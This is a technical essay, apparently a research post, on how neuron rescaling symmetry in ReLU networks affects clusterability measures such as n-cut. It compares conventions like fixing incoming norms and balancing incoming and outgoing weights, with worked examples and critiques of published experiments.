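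Where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is smooth, the theorem follows from the fact that the task gradient has no component in the direction of a rescaling. If $u$ is a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and $v$ its outgoing weights, this means that

$$u \cdot \nabla_u \mathcal{L} - v \cdot \nabla_v \mathcal{L} = 0.$$

Under gradient flow, $\|u\|^2$ changes at the rate $-2\,u \cdot \nabla_u \mathcal{L}$ and $\|v\|^2$ at the rate $-2\,v \cdot \nabla_v \mathcal{L}$. The two rates are equal, so the norm gap $\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2$ does not change.

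In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, all the weights are 1 and both norm gaps are 0. In the version rescaled by $c = 2$, the gaps are 7.5 and −7.5. Gradient flow that starts with gaps of 0 cannot reach the rescaled version, whatever the training data.

More generally, the norm gaps determine the scale. Rescaling a single neuron by $c$ changes its gap to $c^2\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2/c^2$, which increases with $c$, so only one factor gives any particular gap. With several hidden layers the factors interact, but at most one set of factors gives any particular set of gaps, because those factors minimize a strictly convex function of their logarithms. This assumes that a chain of nonzero weights connects every hidden neuron to an input or output. So if all networks started with the same norm gaps and trained by gradient flow, training would itself act as a normalization convention. I think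 this is the best argument for scoring raw weights.

Standard initialization gives all the neurons in a layer nearly the same norm gap. He initialization, a common scheme for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In a network of the size that Filan and colleagues used, a neuron's squared incoming norm is then about 2, and the norms within a layer differ by only a few percent. The squared outgoing norm is also about 2, except in the last hidden layer, where each neuron has only ten outgoing weights, so it is about 0.08. The norm gaps therefore start near 0 in the first three hidden layers and near 1.9 in the last.

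The squared norms of weight matrices can grow while the gap between them stays constant. Du and colleagues trained a network with three weight matrices using small steps, starting with squared norms of about 10 for the first matrix and 1 for the second. After 10,000 steps these had grown to 55.50 and 45.65. The difference between them stayed close to its starting value of 9, but the ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2. Since the n-cut depends on the relative sizes of weights, growth like this makes an initial imbalance less important.

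The norm gap can also affect what a network learns. Nurisso and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If a neuron's outgoing weight starts out larger in absolute value than its incoming norm, the gap is negative, and gradient flow keeps it at that value. The outgoing weight can then never change sign, because the gap would have to be zero or positive when the weight passed through zero. Two rescaling-equivalent networks can therefore learn different functions from the same data. This is a reason to treat scale as a real property of a network during training, even though it doesn't affect what the finished network computes.

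### Finite steps, Adam, dropout and pruning

Real training uses steps of finite size, which change the norm gap. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, derives the exact change per step for whole layers, and the same algebra works for a single neuron. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the gap by

$$\eta^2\left(\|\nabla_u \mathcal{L}\|^2 - \|\nabla_v \mathcal{L}\|^2\right).$$

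The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, for the same reason that gradient flow conserves the gap.

The earlier neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3, so its norm gap is 6 − 9 = −3. On the input (1, 1) it outputs 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the squared gradient norms are 27 for the incoming side and 4 for the outgoing side. A gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the gap from −3 to −2.77. The step makes the neuron more balanced because the side with the smaller weights has the larger gradient here.

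In experiments on small networks without biases, Medeiros found that the total drift grew roughly as $\eta^{1.1}$ to $\eta^{1.6}$, depending on the architecture, width and loss function. For stochastic gradient descent, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that the expected drift is at most proportional to $\eta^2$ times the number of steps if the gradients stay bounded. To check this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The difference between two layers' squared norms was approximately conserved, but each run lasted only 50 steps, while the fully connected networks in the survey trained for more than 9,000 steps before pruning began.

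Larger learning rates can bring training to the *edge of stability*, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian stays near $2/\eta$ and the weights oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) analyzes a model with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and no ReLU. Oscillation shrinks the norm gap, which is the difference between the squared weights, but it usually ends before the gap reaches zero, and the gap then stops changing. If the product of the two weights must equal 1, a stable solution can have a gap of up to about 3.5 when $\eta = 0.5$, and up to about 20 when $\eta = 0.1$. In this model at least, large steps shrink a gap that gradient flow would conserve, which makes extreme scales less likely.

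*Neural Mechanics* (2020) gives equations for how the quantities that gradient flow conserves change under weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite steps, and its experiments on large networks agree with them. So a neuron's scale can still be predictable when training departs from gradient flow.

Adam is a more serious problem, because Filan and colleagues used it for all of the survey's own training runs. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version with infinitely small steps, in which every weight moves at the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters. For two-layer linear networks, they found numerically that no conservation law holds unless the input, hidden layer and output all have size 1.

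This version of Adam changes the norm gap. For example, suppose a neuron has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all equal to 1, and its output on the input (1, 1) is far too low. All three weights grow at the same speed. When each reaches 2, the norm gap has gone from 2 − 1 = 1 to 8 − 4 = 4, whereas gradient flow would have kept it at 1.

The full version of Adam differs from this one, but at each step it typically moves a weight by up to about the learning rate, 0.001 in the survey. Under He initialization, a weight between two hidden layers of 256 neurons is typically about 0.09 in size, so about 90 steps in a consistent direction could double it. The survey's networks trained long enough to drift well away from their initial norm gaps. The neurons in a layer may share some of that drift, because before pruning they all have the same number of incoming weights as one another,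 and likewise for outgoing weights. How much the drift differs between neurons in the same layer has not been measured.

Training can preserve other features of the initial weights even with Adam. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then multiplied weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6. After training on MNIST and pruning, these networks scored 5.750, compared with 8.880 for ordinary networks, and had almost the same test accuracy. The result shows that a raw score can depend heavily on the initial weights, although this change to the weights is not a rescaling.

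Dropout should not break the conservation law by itself. Two rescaling-equivalent networks still compute the same output when the same neurons are switched off in both, so the derivation above applies at every step. But dropout makes the gradients noisier, which could increase the drift from finite steps. The low scores of the dropout networks could therefore be partly due to changes in neuron scale, but Filan and colleagues did not test this.

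Pruning changes the norm gap, because deleting a weight lowers one neuron's outgoing norm and another's incoming norm. It also makes the function the network computes depend on how its neurons were scaled. In the network with two hidden neurons, removing $h_2$ deletes half the weights in each layer and leaves a network that computes half the original output. But in the version rescaled by $c = 2$, the smaller half of the weights in each layer are those into $h_2$ and out of $h_1$. Deleting them leaves no path from input to output, so the network outputs zero. The scale at the time of pruning therefore determines which edges remain, and normalizing afterward can't restore the others.

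## The case for fixing the norm of incoming weights

Training does not reliably fix neurons' scales, but anyone scoring a network can set them by a rule. Such a rule selects one network from each set of rescaling-equivalent networks, so every network in the set gets the same score. Filan and colleagues' rule gives every hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias a norm of √2. They wrote it to protect their clusterability penalty during training, but it works equally well on a trained network and takes only one pass through the weights.

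### How the normalization works

The procedure goes through the hidden layers in order, starting next to the inputs. For each neuron it does the following:

1. Join the incoming weights and the bias into one vector, and compute its norm $x$.
2. If $x$ is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt{2}/x$, which makes their norm √2.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt{2}$.

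The last two steps are a rescaling with $c = \sqrt{2}/x$, so the network's function does not change. The procedure works forward through the layers because step 3 changes the incoming weights of the next layer, which would undo their norms if they had already been set.

The earlier neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3. The norm of its incoming weights and bias together is √6. Rescaling that norm to √2 changes the incoming weights to 1.15 and −0.58, the bias to 0.58 and the outgoing weight to 5.20. The version rescaled by 10, with incoming weights 20 and −10, has norm 10√6 and ends up with the same numbers.

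The same happens in a whole network. Suppose two networks are rescaling-equivalent, with factors $c_j$, and no neuron has norm 0. In the first hidden layer, neuron $j$ has incoming vector $v_j$ in one network and $c_j v_j$ in the other. Step 2 turns both into $\sqrt{2}\,v_j/\|v_j\|$. In step 3, the first network multiplies its weight $w_{jk}$ to the next layer by $\|v_j\|/\sqrt{2}$, and the second multiplies $(c_k/c_j)\,w_{jk}$ by $c_j\|v_j\|/\sqrt{2}$. The factor $c_j$ cancels, so the second network's weight is $c_k$ times the first's. Its bias $b_k$ is also $c_k$ times as large, so the same argument applies to the next layer. At the outputs the factor is 1, so the two networks end up identical.

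A neuron with norm 0 always outputs 0. Step 3 still applies to it and sets its outgoing weights to 0, which changes nothing downstream. The neuron then has no edges and drops out of the graph.

In the earlier example with two hidden neurons, the original network already follows the convention, because each hidden neuron has incoming weights 1 and 1. Normalizing any rescaled version gives back the original network, so the version with $c = 10$, which had an n-cut of 0.02, now scores 1 like the others. Magnitude pruning also becomes consistent if it comes after the normalization, since equivalent networks then have the same small weights to delete.

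### Why √2

Filan and colleagues chose a norm of √2 to keep the benefits of He initialization, which is meant to keep signals at about the same size from layer to layer. If a neuron's input to the ReLU is symmetric around 0, the ReLU halves its mean square. A neuron in the next layer adds up $n$ such outputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight of variance $s$, so the mean square of the sum is $n s/2$ times what it was one layer earlier. Setting $s = 2/n$, as He initialization does, makes this factor 1 and gives the neuron's incoming weights an expected squared norm of 2.

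The first reset therefore barely changes a newly initialized network. The argument for √2 is weaker later in training, because trained weights are not independent of the signals they multiply, so a norm of √2 no longer guarantees that signals keep their size. Any other constant would also pick out a single network from each equivalent set.

### Which norm, and whether to include the bias

In *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same convention to prove a bound on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The norm of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias is 1, unless the neuron is dead, in which case that norm and the outgoing weights must all be 0. They prove that the normalization preserves the network's function and the products of weights along paths. Their procedure covers networks with skip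 connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, because it processes each neuron only after all the neurons that feed it.

Gonon and colleagues allow any norm of the form $(\sum |v_i|^q)^{1/q}$. The normalization preserves the function for every $q$, but their bound is for $q = 1$, the sum of absolute values. The choice of $q$ also affects clusterability, because volume in the weight graph is a sum of absolute values too. Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs, no bias, and a Euclidean norm ($q = 2$) of √2. If only one weight is nonzero, the neuron's incoming edges have a total weight of 1.41. If all 256 weights are equal in size, the total is 22.6, so the neuron adds 16 times as much to its group's volume on the incoming side. With $q = 1$, the total would be the same in both cases.

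The bias raises a similar problem. The graph leaves biases out, but Filan and colleagues include them in the norm, so a large bias shrinks the normalized weights of the edges. If the example neuron had a bias of 10 instead of 1, the total weight of its normalized incoming edges would be 0.41 instead of 1.73. Adding a constant to every pixel of the data and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate would also change the normalized weights, even though the outputs and raw weights would stay the same.

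The preprint *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) scales each neuron so that its incoming weights, without the bias, have norm 1. The weights are then the unit vector perpendicular to the flat boundary where the neuron switches on or off, and the size of the bias is the boundary's distance from the origin. Shifting the data moves the boundary without turning it, so the edge weights stay the same.

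This version doesn't work for a neuron whose incoming weights are all 0 but whose bias is positive. Such a neuron outputs a constant, and its weight norm is 0 at any scale. Kutomanov leaves these neurons at their original scale, so their outgoing edges can still take any size. Including the bias in the norm avoids this problem. For a clusterability score, though, it seems better to leave the bias out and handle constant neurons separately, for example by moving their contribution into the next layer's biases and deleting them.

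### The penalty that the convention was meant to protect

Filan and colleagues used a small network to test their penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. The network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained it on MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, for 10 epochs before pruning and 10 during pruning. The penalty had a weight of 0.1 in the training loss. They kept the network small because computing eigenvalues was slow, though they later traced most of the delay to a coding problem.

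The earlier example showed that this penalty rewards rescaling, and its gradient shows how that happens weight by weight. Let $u$ be the eigenvector for an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that differs from all the others, scaled so that $u^{\top} D u = 1$. Increasing the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$ then changes $\lambda$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (u_i - u_j)^2 - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2).$$

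Strengthening an edge lowers the eigenvalue if its two neurons have equal values in $u$, since the rate is then negative, and weakening it lowers the eigenvalue if they have opposite values. In the example with two hidden neurons and $c$ just above 1, the inputs and $h_1$ have one value, and $h_2$ and the outputs have the opposite value. A gradient step on the penalty therefore strengthens the weights into $h_1$ and out of $h_2$ and weakens the other four, as a larger $c$ would. The reset after each step cancels the part of this change that only rescales neurons.

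These are the results, each averaged over ten networks and scored with 12 groups:

| Penalty? | Pruned? | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 ± 0.030 | 2 of 10 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 93.0% | 93.4% |
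| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 88.8% | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.020 to 8.93 before pruning and from 7.11 to 5.51 after it. Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalized networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. The absolute improvement is clear, but the relative one appears only after pruning. Before pruning, the penalized networks scored worse than their shuffles by more than three standard deviations. The penalty lowered the shuffles' average n-cut by 1.9 and the networks' own n-cut by only 1.1, so the change in weight sizes helped random arrangements more than the trained one.

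After pruning, the gap in the networks' favor grew from 0.32 to 0.80. Accuracy also fell more here, with test error rising from 6.6% to 10.4%.

The normalization may have biased the comparison with the shuffles. In a penalized network, all hidden neurons have the same incoming norm. Shuffling a weight matrix spreads its large weights unevenly, so some neurons in the shuffled copy get larger incoming norms than others. Filan and colleagues do not describe normalizing the shuffled copies, and differences in neuron scale can lower an n-cut, as the two-neuron example showed. This could explain part of the result before pruning. A fairer test would normalize every shuffled copy before scoring it.

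The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the convention. Filan and colleagues say they applied the reset when they used the penalty, so the networks without the penalty were apparently trained and scored without the reset too. They report no run with only the penalty, which would have shown how much rescaling the reset prevented, and no run with only the reset. The case for the reset as a safeguard during training therefore rests on theory. Filan and colleagues also say in their conclusion that they could not make convolutional networks more clusterable by regularization.

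### Useless neurons can still form modules

Fixing the incoming norm stops a penalty from lowering the eigenvalues by rescaling, but the penalty could still lower them by using neurons that do nothing. Step 2 gives a neuron's incoming edges a norm of √2 however little the neuron affects the output. For example, one neuron in the first hidden layer could put all its incoming weight on one corner pixel, which is black in nearly every image, and have outgoing weights of 0. If no other neuron uses that pixel, the neuron and the pixel form an isolated group connected by an edge of weight √2. Three such pairs would bring the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to exactly 0, and the network would lose only three of its 64 first-layer neurons and three uninformative pixels.

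The unpruned networks probably did not go this far, judging by their average score of 8.93. Three isolated pairs add nothing to the n-cut, so even a random division of the other neurons into nine groups of equal volume would score only about 8. The pruned networks' average of 5.51 does not rule this out for them. The sizes of the groups would settle the question, but Filan and colleagues do not give them.

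A network's n-cut can fall for a good reason even when its function stays the same. In the network with two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute the same value, so $h_1$ could supply the first output with weight 2 and $h_2$ the second with weight 2. This changes neither the function nor the incoming norms, but it lowers the n-cut of the division into two lanes from 1 to 0.5. The lower score is reasonable because each output now depends on only one hidden neuron.

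### Leftover scale ends up in the output layer

Normalizing a hidden layer moves its leftover scale into the next layer's weights, but no layer follows the output layer. Kutomanov therefore leaves the output layer unnormalized, since rescaling its weights would change the network's outputs. The output weights then carry the scale of the whole network, so the score depends on the constant chosen for the norm.

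If a network has $H$ hidden layers and no biases, changing the norm from $\sqrt{2}$ to $r\sqrt{2}$ multiplies every hidden neuron's incoming weights by $r$ and the output weights by $1/r^H$, so the output weights change by a factor of $1/r^{H+1}$ relative to the rest. For three hidden layers, using Gonon's constant of 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ makes the output weights four times as large relative to the others.

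This matters whenever some layers are more modular than others. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, again in two lanes. In the first layer, weights within a lane are 4 and weights between lanes are 1. In the output layer all four weights are 2.5, so the lanes mix completely. If the convention sets the incoming norm to $\kappa$, the n-cut of the division into lanes is

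$$\frac{0.4\,s + 1}{s + 1}, \qquad s = \frac{\kappa^2}{17}.$$

This is a weighted average of 0.4, the score of the first layer alone, and 1, the score of the output layer alone. For the same network, the average is 0.97 with $\kappa = 1$, 0.94 with $\kappa = \sqrt{2}$, 0.64 with $\kappa = 5$ and 0.49 with $\kappa = 10$. As $\kappa$ grows, the hidden layers replace the output layer as the main influence on the score. He initialization gives a reason to train with $\kappa = \sqrt{2}$, but no reason to weight the layers this way in a score.

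Two researchers who use the same constant will get the same score for rescaling-equivalent networks. The leftover scale also has a definite meaning. With Gonon's constant of 1, the norm of an output neuron's weights and bias equals the norm of the products of weights along all the paths to that output, which rescaling can't change. However, the leftover scale affects how much the output layer counts, so merely multiplying all of a network's outputs by some factor changes its score.

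Normalization could instead fix the norm of each neuron's outgoing weights, working backward from the outputs, and the leftover scale would then collect in the first layer. One advantage of fixing the incoming norm is that a neuron's incoming weights and bias determine when it is active, and scaling them together by a positive factor doesn't change this. In a network with one hidden layer, the outgoing weights then reflect the neuron's full strength.

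### Batch normalization does not remove the problem

Batch normalization might seem to make a convention unnecessary, because it already standardizes each channel. If $z$ is a channel's value before normalization, the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's running mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. In a trained network all four are constants, so the operation is just a multiplication and a shift. Gonon and colleagues treat it that way, as an ordinary layer without a ReLU. Filan and colleagues fold the multiplication into the edge weights, so a weight $w$ into the channel becomes $w\gamma/\sigma$.

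Folding removes one kind of ambiguity. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 makes $z$ and $\sigma$ 10 times as large once the running statistics update. The folded weight $w\gamma/\sigma$ therefore stays the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the variance. This makes folding better than ignoring batch normalization and using the raw weights.

But the learned factor $\gamma$ can change. Multiplying a channel's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $c > 0$ makes the ReLU's output $c$ times as large. Dividing the next layer's weights from that channel by $c$ then gives the next layer the same values as before, so its batch normalization has the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In the folded graph, these changes multiply the weight of every edge into the channel by $c$ and divide the weight of every edge out of it by $c$, which is exactly a rescaling. Such a rescaling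 could change the ResNet scores through channels inside a block, and it could change the VGG-16 score of 7.800 for ImageNet if that version of the network used batch normalization. If a skip connection carries a channel forward, the channels at both ends of the connection must be rescaled by the same factor.

One remedy is to apply the incoming-norm convention to the folded weights. Another is to set $\gamma = 1$ for every channel and move its size into the next layer. The second gives every channel the same standard deviation on the training data instead of the same weight norm, so the representative depends on the data as well as the weights.

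### A clusterability loss without normalization

A later attempt to train for clusterability did without any such convention. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assign the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix to modules before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure for a matrix $W$ is

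$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same module}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

A matrix with no connections between modules has $C = 1$. With $k$ equal modules and no structure, $C$ is about $1/k$. Golechha and colleagues mostly used four equal modules of neighboring neurons, and added a term to the usual training loss that rewards high $C$. Because the modules are fixed in advance, training doesn't require computing eigenvalues, and $C$ is quick to calculate.

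Two epochs of fine-tuning with the loss raised $C$ in Pythia-70m, a small language model, from 0.24 to 0.97 for four modules and from 0.12 to 0.95 for eight. The benefits for interpretability were mixed. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the part of the network needed to recognize a class had on average 61% more parameters without the loss than with it. But the modules did not specialize in particular tasks more than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks did.

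Golechha and colleagues describe nothing that prevents rescaling. They do not discuss the symmetry or normalize any weights, and the only weight decay they list is for a small transformer trained on modular addition. Scaling a whole matrix leaves $C$ unchanged, because the factor cancels, but scaling individual neurons does not. In a matrix between two hidden layers of ReLU neurons, rescaling two neurons is enough to bring $C$ arbitrarily close to 1. For any nonzero weight inside a module, from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, rescaling $i$ by $1/t$ and $j$ by $t$ multiplies that weight by $t^2$. The other weights out of $i$ and into $j$ are multiplied by only $t$, and the rest of the matrix stays the same, so $C$ approaches 1 as $t$ increases.

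Golechha's fully connected network for MNIST has a matrix of this kind, with 64 neurons on each side. If all its weights were equal, $C$ would be 0.25 for four modules. Rescaling two neurons would raise $C$ to 0.53 with $t = 10$ and to 0.99 with $t = 100$. The network would still compute the same function, and its modules would interact as much as before.

Training probably did not raise $C$ by rescaling neurons, though. The gradient of $C$ with respect to a weight is proportional to $W_{ij}(1 - C)$ inside a module and to $-W_{ij}\,C$ between modules. Plain gradient ascent on $C$ therefore shrinks all the weights between modules at the same relative rate, which really does separate the modules. It rescales a neuron only if the share of the neuron's squared weights inside its module differs from $C$, and at the start of training these shares are all close to $1/k$. The smaller circuits in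 the CIFAR-10 classifier also suggest that the separation is real, because Golechha and colleagues found them by deleting connections and checking performance, and rescaling alone would not change which deletions do harm.

The language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, use GELU, which lacks the exact rescaling symmetry, so the trick with two hidden neurons does not work on them. But they have a normalization layer with learned factors just before each matrix that Golechha and colleagues penalized on the input side. Changing those factors can offset a rescaling of the matrix's rows, which could raise $C$ as high as the largest share of weight that any row has inside its module, but no higher.

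Fixing the norm of incoming weights would prevent rescaling from changing the score of the MNIST network, with little downside. That network has no biases, so every neuron in the second hidden layer would have the same total squared incoming weight. $C$ would then be the unweighted average, over those neurons, of the share of squared incoming weight that comes from within the neuron's own module, so no neuron could dominate it. Golechha and colleagues could check their existing ReLU networks by normalizing them and computing $C$ again.

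## The case for balancing incoming and outgoing weights

When only the incoming norms are fixed, the score depends on the constant chosen for the norm and on the size of the outputs. Balancing avoids both problems by treating the two sides of a neuron alike. A network is *balanced* if each hidden neuron's incoming weights have the same norm as its outgoing weights. The norm can be any $p$-norm with $p > 0$,

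$$\|w\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the two sides have equal sums of absolute weights. With $p = 2$, they have equal Euclidean norms.

### Balancing one neuron at a time

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weights $v$. Rescaling it by $c$ changes the two norms to $c\,\|u\|_p$ and $\|v\|_p/c$, which are equal when

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\|v\|_p}{\|u\|_p}}.$$

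Both norms are then $\sqrt{\|u\|_p\,\|v\|_p}$, a number that no rescaling of this neuron can change.

The earlier neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3. With $p = 2$, its incoming norm is √5 ≈ 2.24 and its outgoing norm is 3, so $c$ is about 1.16. The incoming weights become 2.32 and −1.16, the bias becomes 1.16 and the outgoing weight becomes 2.59. With $p = 1$, nothing changes, because both norms are already 3.

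In a deeper network one pass is not enough, because one neuron's outgoing weights are its neighbours' incoming weights. Take a chain with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

| Step | Input to $h_1$ | $h_1$ to $h_2$ | $h_2$ to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Balance $h_1$ | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Balance $h_2$ | 2.83 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Balance $h_1$ again | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.68 |
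| Balance $h_2$ again | 2.18 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

Balancing $h_2$ unbalances $h_1$, but by less each time, and the weights converge to 2, 2 and 2.

### Why there is only one balanced network

To see that each set of rescaling-equivalent networks contains exactly one balanced network, write each neuron's factor as $c_j = e^{t_j}$, with $t = 0$ at the inputs and outputs, and add up the $p$-th powers of all the rescaled weights:

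$$S(t) = \sum_{i \to j} |w_{ij}|^p\, e^{p(t_j - t_i)}.$$

Each term of $S$ is the exponential of a linear function, so $S$ is convex. Its derivative with respect to $t_j$ is $p$ times the difference between the $p$-th powers of neuron $j$'s incoming and outgoing norms. A network is therefore balanced exactly when $S$ is at its minimum.

The minimum exists if every hidden neuron lies on a path of nonzero weights from an input to an output. If $S$ is below a given value, each edge from $i$ to $j$ on the path limits how far $t_j$ can exceed $t_i$. Adding these limits from the input to a neuron gives an upper limit on its $t$, and adding them from the neuron to the output gives a lower limit. So $S$ can be below that value only in a bounded region.

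The minimum is also unique. If there were two, $S$ would be constant on the line between them, so $t_j - t_i$ would have to stay constant along that line for every edge with a nonzero weight. Since $t$ is fixed at 0 at the inputs, it would also stay constant at every neuron along a path from the inputs, so the two minima would be the same point. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) proves this result for every $p > 0$, and also proves that balancing one layer after another converges to the minimum. *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance* (Baldi, Alexos and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing neurons in random order leads to the same weights.

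Balancing also keeps the n-cut from depending on the scale of the network's outputs. Suppose a balanced network has $q$ weight matrices. Multiplying every weight by $g^{1/q}$, and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies the outputs by $g$ and keeps every neuron balanced. Because the balanced version of a network is unique, the result is the balanced version of the network with rescaled outputs. All its edge weights have changed by the same factor, so its n-cut is the same as before.

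### Dead neurons, biases and skip connections

The argument fails for a neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all 0. If the outgoing weights are all 0, the formula gives $c = 0$, which sets the incoming weights to 0 as well. If the incoming weights are all 0, $c$ is infinite. The remedy in both cases is to delete the neuron, after moving any constant output into the next layer's biases. Deleting one neuron can leave another without incoming or outgoing edges, so deletion has to continue until every remaining neuron lies on a path from an input to an output. Pruned networks are likely to need this step. Deletion also prevents useless neurons from forming isolated groups, whereas fixing the incoming norm does not.

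Stock and colleagues multiply each bias by its neuron's factor but leave biases out of the norm. The norm could also include them, because a bias acts like a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, and the uniqueness argument covers extra inputs. Leaving biases out seems better for the n-cut.

Stock and colleagues use only skip connections with learned weights, so channels don't have to share a factor. The convexity argument still works for shared factors, because sharing only restricts $t$ to a linear subspace, where a strictly convex function has at most one minimum.

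### Balancing algorithms and what they were built for

The procedure dates from 1960, when E. E. Osborne proposed balancing the rows and columns of a square matrix to make its eigenvalues easier to compute accurately. All the network's weights can be put into one matrix $M$, with $w_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, so that each neuron's outgoing weights form a row and its incoming weights form a column. If $C$ is the diagonal matrix of factors, rescaling turns $M$ into $C^{-1}MC$, the kind of transformation Osborne used.

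Osborne's matrices have no inputs or outputs with fixed factors. If the input and output factors were free in a feed-forward network, later layers could get ever smaller factors and all the weights would shrink towards 0. Fixing the input and output factors at 1 has the same effect as merging all the inputs and outputs into one vertex, which turns every path through the network into a loop. Matrix balancing then works if each vertex can reach every other, which is the path condition again.

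Stock and colleagues' version, Equi-normalization, balances all the neurons in a layer at once before moving to the next, which is possible because neurons in the same layer share no edges. Saul (2023), in *Weight-Balancing Fixes and Flows for Deep Learning*, instead updates the factors of all the hidden neurons in parallel. His updates need no learning rate, and the norm never increases as it converges to its minimum. They also work for a wider family of norms, defined by two exponents. Baldi and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind proved convergence but not uniqueness.

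None of these researchers were trying to measure clusterability. Stock and colleagues wanted to improve training, so they ran one cycle of balancing after each gradient step. Balancing doesn't change the function the network computes, but it does change the next gradient. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained in batches of 64 images reached 70.10% accuracy with balancing, 69.38% with batch normalization and 68.60% with neither. With batches of 256, batch normalization did slightly better, reaching 71.37% against 71.14% for balancing. Balancing worked poorly on the deeper ResNet-50.

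On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached 88.94% accuracy without balancing, 86.98% with each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms made equal, and 89.31% with the outgoing norm set to 1.2 times the incoming norm. Better training is therefore a weak reason to prefer exact balance. Also, a scaling that is good for training may not be good for measuring clusterability.

Someone who trains with a clusterability penalty could balance the weights after every step instead of resetting the incoming norms, or, more gently, add a penalty on imbalance. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, penalizes the squared logarithm of the ratio between each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms. In a curve-fitting task with 20 hidden neurons, a penalty weight of 0.05 barely changed the validation error (0.516, against 0.517 without the penalty),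 while a weight of 0.5 raised it to 0.63. The penalty limits rescaling but doesn't rule it out, because whatever pushes the neurons out of balance can still partly offset it.

### Weight decay already favors balance

Another argument for balancing is that training with an $L_2$ penalty, a common method, tends to produce it. Rescaling changes the penalty but not the task loss, so a network that minimizes their total must have the smallest sum of squared weights of all the networks that rescaling can turn it into, and that network is the balanced one for $p = 2$. Baldi and colleagues report that ReLU networks properly trained with an $L_2$ penalty end up with approximately equal norms on both sides of each neuron.

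The speed of this process is easy to work out for gradient flow. Without a penalty, the flow conserves each neuron's norm gap, as Du and colleagues proved. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squares makes $\|u\|^2$ and $\|v\|^2$ each shrink at an extra rate of $2\lambda$, so the gap follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\big) = -2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\big).$$

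The gap between incoming and outgoing weights decays exponentially, regardless of the data. If the penalty covers biases, they count as incoming weights here. In *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, Lindsey and Menon (2025) find a similar exponential approach to balance in networks without ReLUs.

The decay can be slow. After 10,000 small steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.001$, about 14% of the original gap is left. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% is left. Adam changes the speed of the decay, but as long as the penalty is part of the loss, the gap is still zero wherever the gradient of the total loss is zero.

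In the survey by Filan and colleagues, the raw scores of networks trained with $L_2$ regularization should therefore be closer to balanced scores than those of the unregularized networks, whose neurons keep their initial gaps plus whatever drift Adam adds. Some of the difference between the two conditions may come from neuron scale, and balancing every network before scoring it would remove that part.

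Weight decay also makes it less likely that the small groups in the networks Filan and colleagues retrained only looked disconnected because of how their neurons were scaled. An $L_2$ penalty works against such scaling, so if those networks had trained for long enough, the groups probably did have little influence on the rest of the network.

### Why $p = 1$ suits the n-cut

Weight decay is a reason to balance with $p = 2$, but the n-cut adds up absolute weights rather than squares, so balancing with $p = 1$ uses the same sums as the score. The same holds for the channels of convolutional networks.

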